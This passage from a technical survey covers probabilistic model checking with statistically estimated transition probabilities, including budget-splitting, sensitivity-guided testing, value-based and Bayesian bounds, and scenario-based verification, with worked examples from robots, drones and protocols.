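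These are calculations of how many samples it would take to learn the relevant probabilities. In a separate experiment, Meggendorfer and colleagues measured the interval for the value itself. For each of the nine models, they simulated runs from the initial state with random actions and applied the baseline to all the runs. They then applied their improved method to more and more of the same data until its interval was at least as narrow as the baseline's. The table shows five of the nine results.

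| Model | Width of the interval | Runs, baseline | Runs, improved | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FireWire protocol with deadline | 0.075 | 56,160 | 24,732 | 2 |
| Mars rover | 0.556 | 77,400 | 41,662 | 2 |
| Pac-Man | 0.172 | 1,560 | 99 | 16 |
| Wireless network with deadline | 0.914 | 2,483,520 | 179,046 | 14 |
| Address assignment with deadline | 0.042 | 61,140 | 455 | 134 |

Six of the nine ratios were above 10. The improved method was also faster on every model, mostly because it processed less data and a smaller model. On the wireless network with a deadline, the time dropped from about 42 minutes to 13 seconds.

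The 14-fold saving was in reaching an interval of width 0.914, which excludes almost nothing, so it doesn't show how many runs a useful answer would take. The experiment also changed the intervals and the graph together. Meggendorfer and colleagues partly attribute the result on a related wireless model to its distributions, most of which are uniform over 16 successors. Hoeffding's inequality gives far too wide an interval for probabilities near 1/16, so a better interval would have helped even without any change to the graph.

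The calculated and experimental results don't match closely either. The FireWire instance gained a factor of about 100 in the calculation but only 2 in the experiment. The runs all started from the initial state, so the tester couldn't direct them to the few transitions that mattered. All these figures come from the 2024 preprint. In the abstract of the version published in 2025, Meggendorfer and colleagues again put the saving at up to two orders of magnitude, which agrees with the largest ratio in the experiment.

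The verifier cannot reuse the certificate for properties that depend on the dropped transitions. If the engineers later ask how long the robot spends at each spot in the loading bay, the reduced model has no intervals for the transition probabilities this depends on. To answer the question, they must either have reserved part of δ for it in advance or accept a larger total failure probability. If the engineers know all the requirements beforehand, the verifier can keep every transition that affects at least one of them and drop the rest.

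### Giving important transitions larger shares

After these reductions, the remaining transitions may still differ greatly in importance, so an even division among them isn't necessarily the best. To find the best one, suppose that an error of size c in transition probability i changes the value by about sᵢ · c. The number sᵢ is the sensitivity of the value to that probability. With nᵢ samples and a share δᵢ, a Hoeffding interval has half-width √(ln(2/δᵢ)/(2nᵢ)). If every probability is at the bad end of its interval, the guaranteed value falls below the estimate by roughly

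Σ gᵢ · √ln(2/δᵢ), where gᵢ = sᵢ / √(2nᵢ).

The verifier wants to make this margin as small as possible while keeping Σ δᵢ = δ. At the best division, moving a tiny amount of δ from one transition to another makes no difference, so each transition must benefit equally from a little more. The rate of benefit for transition i is

gᵢ / (2 · δᵢ · √ln(2/δᵢ)).

Setting these rates equal gives

δᵢ proportional to gᵢ / √ln(2/δᵢ).

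The share appears on both sides of the equation, but a few rounds of substitution and rescaling solve it. The solution is the global minimum because the margin is convex in the shares. Each transition's share is roughly proportional to its importance, with a small correction from the logarithm.

Dividing the budget unevenly gains little. If there are two transitions and the first has a g ten times that of the second, the best division of δ = 0.05 is 0.0464 for the first and 0.0036 for the second. The ratio is nearly 13 to 1, but the total margin is only about 5% smaller than with an even split.

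Larger models have more to gain, but the logarithm still imposes a limit. Suppose that only ten of 10,000 transitions matter, and the verifier raises their shares from δ/10,000 to δ/10. The number of samples that each needs for the same width falls in the ratio

ln(2/0.005) / ln(2/0.000005) ≈ 6.0 / 12.9,

which is a saving of about 2.15. Leaving the other 9,990 transitions out of the test programme matters much more. If the engineers can test each transition separately and had planned the same number of tests for each, this cuts the total a thousandfold before any change in the shares.

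Meggendorfer and colleagues plan to develop methods for finding the states where a larger share of the budget would improve the value most, possibly by stochastic gradient descent. Judging by the formula, such methods would give modest gains once the irrelevant transitions are gone.

### Deciding what to test

Reallocating tests gains more than reallocating shares. Suppose the shares are equal and the engineers can afford N tests in total. Minimising the same margin over the nᵢ makes

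nᵢ proportional to sᵢ^(2/3).

For two transitions whose sensitivities differ by a factor of ten, the one with the higher sensitivity gets about 4.6 times as many tests, and the margin falls by about 14% compared with equal testing. Uneven shares reduced it by only 5%. A transition with zero sensitivity gets no tests.

Software engineers have used this idea to verify systems built from separate components. They start from formal verification with confidence intervals, a technique that Calinescu and colleagues published in 2016 and that the tool FACT implements. The technique models the system as a Markov chain with some unknown probabilities. FACT first computes a confidence interval for each unknown probability from test or monitoring data, then derives an algebraic formula for the property being verified in terms of these probabilities, and finally combines the intervals and the formula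 into a confidence interval for the property.

Alasmari, Calinescu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction*, apply this to a service that monitors patients at home. The service depends on three outside providers, for medical analysis, pharmacy deliveries and alarms, whose success probabilities are unknown. One requirement is that a call to the analysis provider should lead to a failed alarm with probability below 0.0003. In the workflow that they describe, this probability is

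p(analysis succeeds) × p(analysis calls for an alarm) × (1 − p(alarm succeeds)),

and the middle factor is known from previous use. The pharmacy provider doesn't appear in the formula, so testing it can't help to settle this requirement, although it does matter for another one on the list.

Alasmari and colleagues' method, VERACITY, decides which components to test next. It recalculates the interval after each round of tests and stops when the whole interval lies on one side of the required limit. For example, if the 99% interval for a web server's success rate is 0.76 to 0.98, the rate could be above or below a required minimum of 0.92, so more tests are needed. VERACITY chooses components using several factors, including how sensitive the property is to each one and the resources a test uses, such as money for a provider's fee or battery power. When engineers replace one component of an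 existing system, VERACITY assigns most of the new tests to that component because the others already have plenty of data. Alasmari and colleagues tried the method on the patient service and an online shop, and report that it was more efficient than testing all components equally.

The formula in the second stage of FACT can grow exponentially with the number of unknowns. Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023) avoid this formula in *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains* by computing the sensitivities directly. They write the robust value as the solution of a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, and differentiate this solution with respect to the number of samples behind each interval. The derivative estimates how much one more sample for a given probability would improve the guaranteed bound.

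This differs from the sensitivity to the probability itself. In their example, a vehicle may slip on each of the five kinds of terrain it crosses, and the user wants an upper bound on its expected travel time in steps.

| Terrain | Tests so far | Sensitivity of travel time to slipping | Effect of one more test on the upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 | 16.00 | −2.74 |
| 2 | 36 | 2.93 | −0.02 |
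| 3 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 22.96 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 22 | 8.59 | −0.16 |

Travel time is most sensitive to terrain 4, but the user has already tested it 60 times. One more test of terrain 1 lowers the bound by about 2.7 steps, nearly forty times as much as one more test of terrain 4. The vehicle's route never crosses terrain 3, so the 30 tests there were useless for this property.

The calculation adds little time once the verifier has the robust value. On a model with 20,000 states and 1,000 unknown probabilities, finding the value took 340 seconds and finding the most useful probability to test took another 3.5 seconds. The derivative doesn't always exist, because a small change in an interval can abruptly change which distribution is worst. Badings and colleagues give a test for whether it exists. Their method covers only Markov chains, so the user must choose a policy first.

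They also used the derivatives to direct testing on two models, a grid with 100 kinds of terrain and a drone model with 1,053 unknown probabilities. After 100 initial tests of each probability, the program repeatedly chose one for further testing. Choosing the one with the largest derivative brought the bound towards the true value faster than testing uniformly, picking the widest interval, or weighting each interval's width by the expected number of visits.

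Each interval in this experiment has 90% confidence separately, so the bounds don't have a joint guarantee. Dividing a total failure probability of 0.1 evenly would make the intervals about 1.6 times as wide on the grid and 1.8 times as wide on the drone model. Since every interval in a model would widen by the same factor, the derivative-based choice would probably still perform best. The results are therefore good evidence about where to test, but the bounds are too optimistic for a verifier to report.

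### Shares that depend on the data

Sensitivities usually have to come from data, but the verifier generally may not use the same data to set the shares, because the union bound covers only a division fixed in advance. If the verifier tries many divisions after seeing the results and keeps the one with the best bound, the selection is biased towards bounds that are too optimistic, and the claim is false whenever the chosen bound is false.

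Suppose, as an extreme case, that the robot can choose among ten routes to the dock, all with the same success probability and all tested equally often. The verifier gives the whole 5% to the route with the most successes and gives the other nine a lower bound of 0, which is always correct. The shares add up to 5%, but the route with the most successes is also the one whose test results give the highest lower bound. The claim is therefore false if the test results for any of the ten routes would have given too high a bound. If this happens with probability 5% for each route, the claim is false with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

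The guarantee still holds if the verifier sets each transition's share δᵢ without using that transition's own test results. For any given share, the transition's interval misses with probability at most δᵢ, so its overall probability of missing is at most the average of δᵢ over the possible outcomes of the other data. The shares always add up to at most δ, so their averages do too. The verifier can base the shares on the graph, engineering judgement or tests of an earlier version of the system.

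The engineers can also set aside some tests as a pilot, estimate the sensitivities from it, fix the shares, and then compute the intervals from the remaining tests only. Using 10% of the tests this way widens the intervals by about 5%, which cancels the whole gain in the example with two transitions. Pilot data are more useful for deciding what to test next, where the potential savings are larger.

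This rule also applies to FACT. Alasmari and colleagues summarize its technique but don't explain how the tool divides the overall confidence level among the unknown probabilities. A division fixed beforehand would be safe, but searching for the narrowest final interval on the same data would need a separate proof. A user who relies on the stated level should find out which method the tool uses.

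Adaptive testing is safer than adaptive shares, as long as the verifier uses confidence intervals that hold simultaneously at every sample size. VERACITY's repeated checks and the derivative-based choice of tests both need such intervals because they can make the sample size depend on earlier results.

The graph-based savings don't raise this problem when the verifier knows the graph in advance, because the same transitions drop out regardless of the test results. If the verifier has to learn the graph, it can reserve part of δ for the chance of getting the graph wrong and divide the rest by a rule that depends only on the graph. The rule assigns the true graph one fixed set of shares, which the verifier uses whenever it learns the graph correctly. The reserved part of δ covers the cases where it doesn't.

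## Bounding the value instead of each transition probability

After the verifier drops every irrelevant transition, each remaining probability still gets its own interval. But the engineers want to make a claim about one number, the value, and value iteration uses the probabilities at a state-action pair only through the average Σ P(r)·V(r), where r runs over the possible next states. A verifier that can bound this average directly doesn't need an interval for each probability.

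Petrik and Russell (2019) take this idea furthest in *Beyond Confidence Regions*. They argue that the uncertainty set doesn't have to contain the true model with high probability, as long as the bound calculated from it is valid. Most work still requires the set to contain the true model with high probability. In *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026), for example, the guarantee depends on making each set large enough to contain the true distribution at the required confidence.

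The weaker condition is enough to guarantee a valid lower bound. Let V̂ be the robust value of a fixed policy. Suppose that at every state, the worst-case average of V̂ over the uncertainty set is no higher than its average under the true probabilities. Then one round of ordinary value iteration with the true probabilities, starting from V̂, can't lower the value at any state. The next round starts from values that are at least as high, so it can't lower them either, and the rounds converge to the policy's true value, which is therefore at least V̂. (For reachability, the verifier first has to merge end components and set dead ends to 0.) The argument assumes nothing about the true probabilities beyond this condition on their average of V̂.

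The corridor gains nothing from this, because each segment has only two successors. The gains come at pairs with many.

### One average over fifty successors

Suppose an action can lead to any of 50 next states, 25 with value 1 and 25 with value 0. In 10,000 tests, each next state came up 200 times, so the estimated average value is 0.5. We need a lower bound on the true average, and the error probability allotted to this state-action pair is δ = 0.05.

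| Method | Lower bound on the average |
| --- | --- |
| Box of 50 Clopper-Pearson intervals | 0.39 |
| L1 ball around the whole distribution | 0.46 |
| Hoeffding's inequality applied to the average itself | 0.49 |

The box does worst mainly because it allows the probabilities of all 25 good successors to be at the lower ends of their intervals at once, whereas real sampling errors would mostly cancel. Dividing δ by 50 contributes little to the gap.

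The L1 ball contains every distribution whose total absolute difference from the estimate is at most

√( (2/n) · ln(2^m/δ) ),

where m is the number of successors. The term 2^m comes from a union bound. The L1 distance between two distributions is twice the largest difference in the probability that they give to any group of successors. There are 2^m groups, and the verifier applies Hoeffding's inequality to each. The radius therefore grows with the square root of m, and a pair needs samples roughly in proportion to its number of successors. Petrik and Russell show that if the verifier knew the order of the successors' values beforehand, only m groups would matter and ln(2^m) would shrink to ln(m).

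In the last row of the table, each test counts as one draw of V, a number between 0 and 1, and the bound is on the mean of these draws. The calculation doesn't use the number of successors, but the verifier has to fix V before seeing the data.

The loss is also smaller when the values V(r) are closer together. Errors in the probabilities sum to zero, so adding a constant to every V(r) doesn't change the error in the average, which depends only on the spread of V. If the two values were 0.9 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, every loss in the table would be ten times smaller. With a box, this holds only if the verifier makes the probabilities sum to 1, as the sort-and-fill procedure does. Multiplying each value by the lower end of its probability interval and giving the leftover probability a value of 0 would yield about 0.75 here, compared with 0.94 from sort-and-fill.

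*Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, Chen and Chi, 2026) studies how many samples per state-action pair are needed to find a near-optimal robust policy. Up to logarithmic factors, that number depends on the spread of a value-like function over the states, not on the number of states. This also suggests that planning doesn't require learning every transition probability accurately. However, the user supplies the radius of the uncertainty sets, so the result doesn't show how a verifier should build them from data.

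### The value-based test

Kueffner and colleagues build one set for all the successor probabilities at a pair, then find the lowest average of V over that set. The set comes from a kind of betting game. Before each test, the verifier predicts the outcome from the earlier results alone, giving successor r a probability L(r). For a candidate distribution Q, the verifier then multiplies together one ratio per test:

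M(Q) = Π L(z) / Q(z), where z is the outcome of each test.

If Q is the true distribution, the expected value of each ratio is Σ Q(r) · L(r)/Q(r) = 1, however good or bad the prediction. M(Q) then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays only fair games. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this money ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The verifier discards every Q with M(Q) above 1/δ, so with probability at least 1−δ, the true distribution stays in the set at every sample size.

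Taking logarithms shows the shape of the set. Q stays in if

n · Σ P̂(r) · ln( P̂(r)/Q(r) ) ≤ ln(1/δ) + R,

where P̂ holds the observed frequencies. The sum on the left is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly Q explains those frequencies. R measures how much worse the running predictions did than P̂ would have done with hindsight.

The lowest average over this set has a convenient form. If every successor has come up at least once, the minimising distribution is

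Q(r) proportional to N(r) / (η + V(r)),

where N(r) is the count for successor r and η is a single unknown number. When η is very large, Q is close to the observed frequencies. As η falls, probability moves towards the successors with low values, and M(Q) rises steadily. The verifier only has to find the η at which M(Q) = 1/δ, which it can do by bisection, repeatedly halving the range that contains η.

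Suppose 100 tests of action a at the junction from the first section led to the stairwell 10 times (value 0), the side room 30 times (value 0.6) and the dock 60 times (value 1), so the estimated average value is 0.78. Before each test, the verifier predicts each successor with probability (times seen so far + 1)/(tests so far + 3). The product of these predictions for the observed results is 2·10!·30!·60!/102!, regardless of their order. This gives R ≈ 4.1, while ln(1/δ) ≈ 3.0, again with δ = 0.05.

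| η | Stairwell | Side room | Dock | M(Q) | Average of V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.170 | 0.319 | 0.511 | 0.2 | 0.702 |
| 0.5 | 0.229 | 0.313 | 0.458 | 12.7 | 0.646 |
| 0.475 | 0.235 | 0.311 | 0.454 | 20 | 0.641 |
| 0.4 | 0.255 | 0.307 | 0.438 | 117 | 0.622 |

The threshold is 1/0.05 = 20, so the lower bound is 0.641. The same search with the signs of the values reversed gives an upper bound of about 0.88.

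With three successors, the gain over a box is small. Three separate intervals built from the same kind of test, which are therefore also valid at every sample size, give 0.624. Three Clopper-Pearson intervals give about 0.67, which is better than either, but they are valid only for a sample size fixed in advance.

With the 50 successors from before, the value-based test gives 0.42 and the corresponding box gives 0.34. The test halves the loss, which would otherwise take roughly four times as many samples. It also beats the fixed-size Clopper-Pearson box, which gives 0.39. But R is about 134, so only 3 of the 137 on the right-hand side of the inequality comes from δ. The rest is there because the 50 probabilities are unknown. The test's set contains the true distribution with probability 1−δ and gets wider as the number of successors grows, although Kueffner and colleagues describe the test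 as avoiding the estimation of probabilities altogether.

Their own simulations cover distributions with 2, 5, 10 and 50 successors, in four shapes from nearly uniform to one dominant successor. For each kind they generated 20 distributions and 40 random sets of values, drew 100,000 samples, and measured the gap between the highest and lowest average that each method allowed. The value-based test was always among the best methods, and was sometimes more precise than Clopper-Pearson intervals that used the whole failure probability at a single sample size. They say their implementation is sometimes numerically unstable, so they round conservatively.

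### Why the bound has to hold for every V

The last row of the first table, at 0.49, was better than any result the value-based test can give. However, V had to be fixed beforehand, and a verifier usually computes V from the same data.

In an extreme case, all 50 successors are equally likely, and after the 10,000 tests we give value 1 to those that came up more than 200 times and value 0 to the others. The estimated average is then about 0.028 too high, because the successors with value 1 are exactly those whose frequencies are overestimates. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of only 0.012, so its bound is false almost every time, but the L1 ball's margin of 0.043 is wide enough to cover the error.

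V can depend on a pair's own results, even though value iteration doesn't choose V to be as misleading as possible. If the robot can return to the junction from the side room, the side room's value includes the chance of going through the junction again, which the verifier estimates from the tests at the junction. Kueffner and colleagues therefore require the bound to hold simultaneously for every sample size and every V, within a single probability statement. As with an interval MDP, every bound calculated from their set is valid if the set contains the true distribution, so the verifier can update V after every sample without using more of the failure budget.

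A model without loops doesn't need this protection. The values of a pair's successors depend only on tests further along, which are independent of the tests at the pair itself if the tester fixed all the sample sizes in advance. The verifier can then work backwards from the goal and treat V as fixed at each step. Nobody seems to have measured how much error the dependence causes in models with loops. The error is probably small in most of them, but a guarantee can't rely on that.

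### Percentiles and likely value functions

Bayesian methods avoid the problem by treating the observed data as fixed and the true model as uncertain. They start with a prior, a probability distribution over possible models that expresses what the user believes before testing, and update it with the data to get a posterior. Under the posterior, any V computed from the data is also fixed.

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, study a goal that makes no mention of sets. It is to find the policy and the largest number y such that

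P( the policy's value in the true model ≥ y ) ≥ 1−δ,

where the probability is over the uncertain model. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, explains that this percentile criterion is NP-hard to optimise in general, so no efficient exact method is likely to exist. Delage and Mannor instead maximise a simpler expression, whose result approaches the best percentile as the smallest number of observations at any pair grows. That expression isn't convex either, although general-purpose optimisers found useful solutions.

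Petrik and Russell use robust MDPs to get a lower bound on such a percentile. They study batch learning with discounted rewards, where the value is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Both constructions they propose still divide δ evenly over the state-action pairs.

The simpler method, BCI, draws many distributions from the posterior at each pair and takes the smallest L1 ball around their mean that contains all but a fraction δ/(number of pairs) of them. The other, RSVF, starts from a given V. It computes the average of V under each posterior draw and finds the level g that all but the same fraction of these averages exceed. Any uncertainty set that includes at least one distribution under which V averages g or less then gives a valid bound for this V.

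Their example has three successors that came up 3, 2 and 5 times, with a uniform prior. Let V be 1 for the third successor and 0 for the others, and let this pair use a whole δ of 0.1. The three methods then give these lower bounds on the third probability:

| Set | Lower bound |
| --- | --- |
| L1 ball from Hoeffding's inequality | 0.03 |
| Smallest L1 ball from the posterior (BCI) | about 0.2 |
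| Level g for this V (RSVF) | 0.29 |

The last figure could come from a set containing a single distribution, such as (0.41, 0.30, 0.29). The bound is still valid, even though the posterior probability that this is exactly the true distribution is zero.

V and the sets depend on each other, so RSVF keeps a list of likely value functions. For each pair, it builds the smallest L1 ball that is adequate for every V on the list. It then solves the robust MDP and checks whether the balls are also adequate for the resulting V. If so, it stops. Otherwise it adds the new V to the list and repeats. The loop may never end, in which case the user can fall back on BCI for the pairs that fail the check. The guarantee covers only the policy and value that RSVF returns, so a new property needs a new calculation and its own share of δ.

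In their first experiment, Petrik and Russell tested the methods on a single pair with five successors worth 1 to 5, using 200 simulated data sets and 95% confidence. BCI gave tighter bounds than Hoeffding's inequality, and RSVF gave the tightest. The bounds from BCI and Hoeffding's inequality were never wrong, while RSVF's were wrong about 5% of the time, the most a 95% guarantee allows. They then tested the methods on two complete MDPs. On RiverSwim, a standard test problem, BCI with a uniform prior was only slightly better than Hoeffding's inequality, while RSVF was much better. On a pest control model with an informative prior, both Bayesian methods improved the bound, and RSVF again did best. No method gave a false bound on either MDP, so even RSVF was too conservative when it had to combine many pairs.

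These experiments are weaker evidence for the size of the gain than the plots suggest. Petrik and Russell say that the choice of prior can make the advantage arbitrarily large or small. They also used only 1,000 posterior draws per state-action pair. The pest-control model has 40 pairs and a δ of 0.1, so each pair's share of δ is 0.0025, and the level g depends on the two or three lowest draws.

Later work gives a firmer estimate. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares sets that depend on V with Bayesian credible regions, which contain the true distribution with a stated posterior probability. For large samples, there are directions in which the credible region is wider by a factor of at least

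√(χ² quantile with m−1 degrees of freedom) / (normal quantile),

where m is the number of states. At 95% this is about 1.5 for three states and 5 for fifty, and it grows with the square root of m. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) drops the sets and treats the percentile criterion as one member of a family of problems that differ in how they summarise a policy's value over the uncertain models. The percentile is one such summary and the plain average is another.

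### What a credible level promises

A 95% confidence bound is correct for at least 95% of the datasets the true model could generate, whatever that model is. A 95% Bayesian bound instead has a 95% posterior probability of being correct, given the data actually observed. If the true model is drawn from the prior, the Bayesian bound's coverage, meaning how often it is correct over random datasets, also averages 95% across models. For a particular model, its coverage can be far from 95%.

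Suppose the engineers have a new part whose true reliability is 0.95, and their prior is as optimistic as if they had already seen 200 flawless tests. They run 100 real tests and report the value that the reliability exceeds with 95% posterior probability. With five failures, a typical result, they would report 0.965. The reported value is too high whenever they see eight failures or fewer, which happens about 94% of the time. With a uniform prior, it would be too high less than 4% of the time.

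This is the main objection to the Bayesian guarantee. Petrik and Russell's experiments don't really address it, because the single-pair tests drew the true distribution from the same prior the method used. RiverSwim is a partial exception, because its true model wasn't drawn from the uniform prior and the bounds still held.

The usual reply is that a prior can contain knowledge, such as how a species reproduces, and that discarding it is wasteful when data are scarce. Frequentist verifiers also rely on outside knowledge when they assume a transition graph or a value for p_min. Enough data will also outweigh any reasonable prior, but this argument is weaker when data are scarce, which is when the Bayesian bounds are most attractive.

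The test of Kueffner and colleagues can use a prior without depending on it. They allow any rule for predicting the next outcome, including one based on a prior, and the fair-game argument works whether or not the predictions are good. For the part with five failures in 100 tests, predictions from the optimistic prior give a lower bound of 0.82, compared with 0.84 from a uniform prior, and both bounds are true. If the part is excellent and passes all 100 tests, the optimistic predictions raise the bound from 0.93 to 0.97. The Bayesian bound would be 0.99. A user who is sure of the prior might reasonably prefer 0.99, but 0.97 is easier to defend in a safety claim that other people have to accept.

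## Sampling whole models and checking the property on each

In a Bayesian method, the distribution over models describes the user's beliefs about one unknown system. Sometimes the system itself varies, and the distribution describes that variation. A drone that carries parcels across the same valley every day meets different wind each day, which changes its transition probabilities throughout the valley. An engineer who can sample days can draw one day's weather, build the MDP for it and check the property on that MDP, treating the whole model as a single observation. This requires no intervals for individual transitions, so there are no separate error probabilities to add up. The result describes the share of days on which the property holds.

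*Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain MDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) proposed this approach. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) revised it and corrected an error in the earlier bounds. Both papers use parametric MDPs, whose transition probabilities are formulas containing parameters such as the chance of a gust in one part of the valley. An environment assigns a value to every parameter, which gives an ordinary MDP. The environments follow a distribution that can be unknown, as long as the engineer can draw independent samples from it.

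Sampling all the parameters together also preserves the relationships between them. An interval MDP allows a strong north wind at one state and a strong south wind at the next, because each is possible separately. Cubuktepe and colleagues argue that treating the weather at different states as independent is unrealistic. A sampled environment contains only combinations of wind that occur together.

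### When every sampled environment passes

Suppose the engineers require the drone to reach its target with probability at least 0.9, using the best policy for the day's weather. They draw N environments, a model checker computes the value in each, and all N meet the threshold. If more than a share ε of all environments failed, a single draw would pass with probability below 1−ε, and all N would pass with probability below (1−ε)^N. The engineers can therefore claim, with confidence 1−(1−ε)^N, that a new environment fails with probability at most ε. (In this section ε is a share of environments, not an error in the value.)

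Setting (1−ε)^N equal to the failure budget δ gives

ε = 1 − δ^(1/N).

For N = 1,000 and a confidence of 1−10⁻⁶, ε is about 0.0137, or five days a year. At 95% confidence it would be 0.0030, so cutting δ by a factor of 50,000 makes the bound only 4.6 times larger. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/ε. To reduce ε to 0.001 at a confidence of 1−10⁻⁶, 13,809 sampled environments would all have to pass.

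The same bound holds if the engineers choose the threshold afterwards, as the worst value among the N samples. For more than a share ε of environments to lie below that value, all N draws must have missed the worst ε of the distribution, which happens with probability at most (1−ε)^N. This is the simplest case of the scenario approach, a theory from robust optimisation. It deals with problems that have a constraint for every possible environment, by enforcing only the constraints for the sampled ones. In the general theorem, which Badings and colleagues take from Campi and Garatti, the chance that the solution violates more than a share ε of all constraints is at most

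Σ (from i = 0 to d−1) C(N,i) · ε^i · (1−ε)^(N−i),

where d is the number of quantities the user optimises, and C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. Choosing a threshold means optimising one quantity, so only the term (1−ε)^N remains.

Drawing more samples tends to give a weaker requirement that holds in more environments. Badings and colleagues repeatedly drew samples for a model of a retransmission protocol, where the requirement was an upper limit on an expected cost. With 1,000 samples, the limit that all of them met held in at least 99.54% of environments, at 99% confidence. With 10,000 samples, that figure rose to 99.95%, but the limit was also higher on average, because a larger sample is more likely to include a bad environment.

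### When some environments fail

A drone may well be unable to fly safely in a rare storm, so some sampled environments usually miss a threshold fixed in advance. If k of the N samples fail, Badings and colleagues discard them and take as a lower bound on the passing share the number t that solves

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N,i) · (1−t)^i · t^(N−i) = δ/N.

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the passing share were exactly t. The division by N comes from a union bound. Because k is unknown before sampling, the proof assigns δ/N to each value of k from 0 to N − 1. If all N samples fail, the bound is 0.

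This division is unnecessary when the threshold is fixed in advance. Each environment either passes or fails, so k has a binomial distribution, and the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, which solves the same equation with δ in place of δ/N, is valid. If 20 of 100 environments fail, the published bound on the passing share at 90% confidence is 0.654, while the Clopper-Pearson bound is about 0.74.

However, the division makes all N bounds hold at once, so the engineers can choose any threshold after seeing the results and still have a valid bound for it. A user needs this to plot the passing share against the threshold, but not to check one fixed requirement.

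### Why the size of the model drops out

The formulas don't contain the number of states, transitions or parameters. A model checker reduces each environment to one value, which gives one pass or fail even if the model has a million uncertain transitions. The statistical argument then treats the results for N environments as N tosses of a coin.

Badings and colleagues tested this on the drone with 900 parameters and about 10,000 states. They drew 5,000 environments from each of three weather distributions. With evenly distributed weather, they could claim with confidence 0.9999 that on at least 90.6% of days some policy reaches the target with probability 0.9 or more. For the other two distributions, which had a stronger wind in one direction, the figure was about 77%. The procedure took 9.5 minutes for one distribution. The bounds imply that about 7% of the samples failed under the even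 distribution. Clopper-Pearson with the whole δ would then have given about 91.3%, so with this many samples the unnecessary division of δ lowered the bound by only about 0.7 percentage points.

They also ran standard benchmarks with two to four parameters and uniform distributions. The table gives some of their bounds from 25,000 samples, each at a confidence of 0.9999. The last column is 1 minus the sum of the two bounds.

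| Model | States | Passing share, at least | Failing share, at least | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consensus protocol, small | 272 | 0.290 | 0.676 | 0.034 |
| Retransmission protocol | 19,720 | 0.070 | 0.910 | 0.020 |
| Consensus protocol, large | 22,656 | 0.072 | 0.908 | 0.020 |
| Fault-tolerant circuit | 865,592 | 0.206 | 0.763 | 0.030 |
| Anonymity protocol | 8,364,409 | 0.420 | 0.544 | 0.036 |

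The undecided share is almost the same for the smallest and the largest model. It is smaller where nearly all environments fail, because a binomial estimate is more precise near 0 or 1. The number of states doesn't reliably predict computing time either. A thousand samples took 157 seconds on the circuit but only 0.17 seconds on the much larger anonymity protocol.

These results also show that, with many samples, a slightly weaker claim can be made with much higher confidence. On a smaller version of the circuit, Badings and colleagues could confirm with only 97.5% confidence that at least 73.3% of environments fail. Lowering the bound to 73.27% raised the confidence to 99.99%.

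### Learning the value as a function of the parameters

Engineers can't tell from the passing share which environments fail. *Scenario Approach for Parametric Markov Models* (Liu, Turrini and colleagues, 2023) fits a polynomial to the sampled values to approximate the value at any parameter setting. The method chooses the coefficients that minimise the largest error λ on the samples. Scenario theory then guarantees, with confidence 1−δ, that the polynomial is within λ of the true value on at least a share 1−ε of the parameter space. The method covers Markov chains and by default assumes a uniform distribution over the parameters.

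In a small example with two parameters, p between 0.01 and 0.09 and q between 0.25 and 0.8, the exact success probability is

q² / (q + 2p − 2pq).

Liu and colleagues used 280 samples to obtain the approximation −0.035 + 1.063q − 0.718p, with λ = 0.011 and with ε and δ both 0.05. At the corner where p = 0.01 and q = 0.25, the error is about 0.012, slightly more than λ. The guarantee allows this because it permits errors larger than λ on up to 5% of the region. A user who picks out a particular environment, such as the one where the polynomial is highest, should therefore check that environment directly, as Liu and colleagues do when they search for counterexamples.

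The number of parameters matters again here, because every coefficient is a quantity fitted to the samples. Their sufficient sample size is

N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + m),

where m is the number of coefficients plus one for λ. With ε = δ = 0.05, a quadratic polynomial takes 400 samples for two parameters and 2,800 for ten. For the 900 parameters of the drone, it would take more than 16 million. The formula is also looser than it has to be. For a plain maximum, with m = 1, it asks for 160 samples, whereas (1−ε)^N ≤ δ needs only 59.

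The approach is useful in practice for models whose exact formula is too large to compute. On 936 benchmark problems about probabilities, with a limit of ten minutes each, the model checkers PRISM and Storm found the exact formula for 522 and 576, respectively. The tool of Liu and colleagues found a linear approximation for 594 on one processor thread and 629 on eight. The difference was greater on 620 problems about expected rewards, of which PRISM solved 153, Storm 224 and the new tool 302. Finding an approximation is easier than finding the exact formula, so these counts show what a user can obtain in ten minutes, not which tool is better at the same task.

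### A share of environments or one unknown system?

The scenario approach avoids dividing δ over the transitions partly because its guarantee is about a population of systems, and the verifier can know each sampled system exactly. A union bound instead applies to one fixed, unknown system, and its confidence refers to the data collected about that system.

The corridor robot from the earlier sections shows why one can't replace the other. The engineers have ten intervals for one real corridor. They could draw crossing probabilities at random from these intervals and find that 99% of the resulting models meet some threshold. But the real corridor's crossing probabilities are fixed, not drawn this way, and may be among the 1% that fail. The 99% also depends on the distribution the engineers chose. If they drew models from a Bayesian posterior instead, the percentage would estimate the posterior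 probability that the corridor meets the threshold, but it would depend on the prior, like the Bayesian bounds of the previous section.

For a single installation, the engineers need a union bound or another method for a fixed system. They need a worst-case method if the requirement must hold in every environment, or if an attacker can choose the environment. A scenario bound allows rare failures and doesn't limit how bad they are. In the environments that fail, the drone's chance of reaching its target could be 0.89 or 0.

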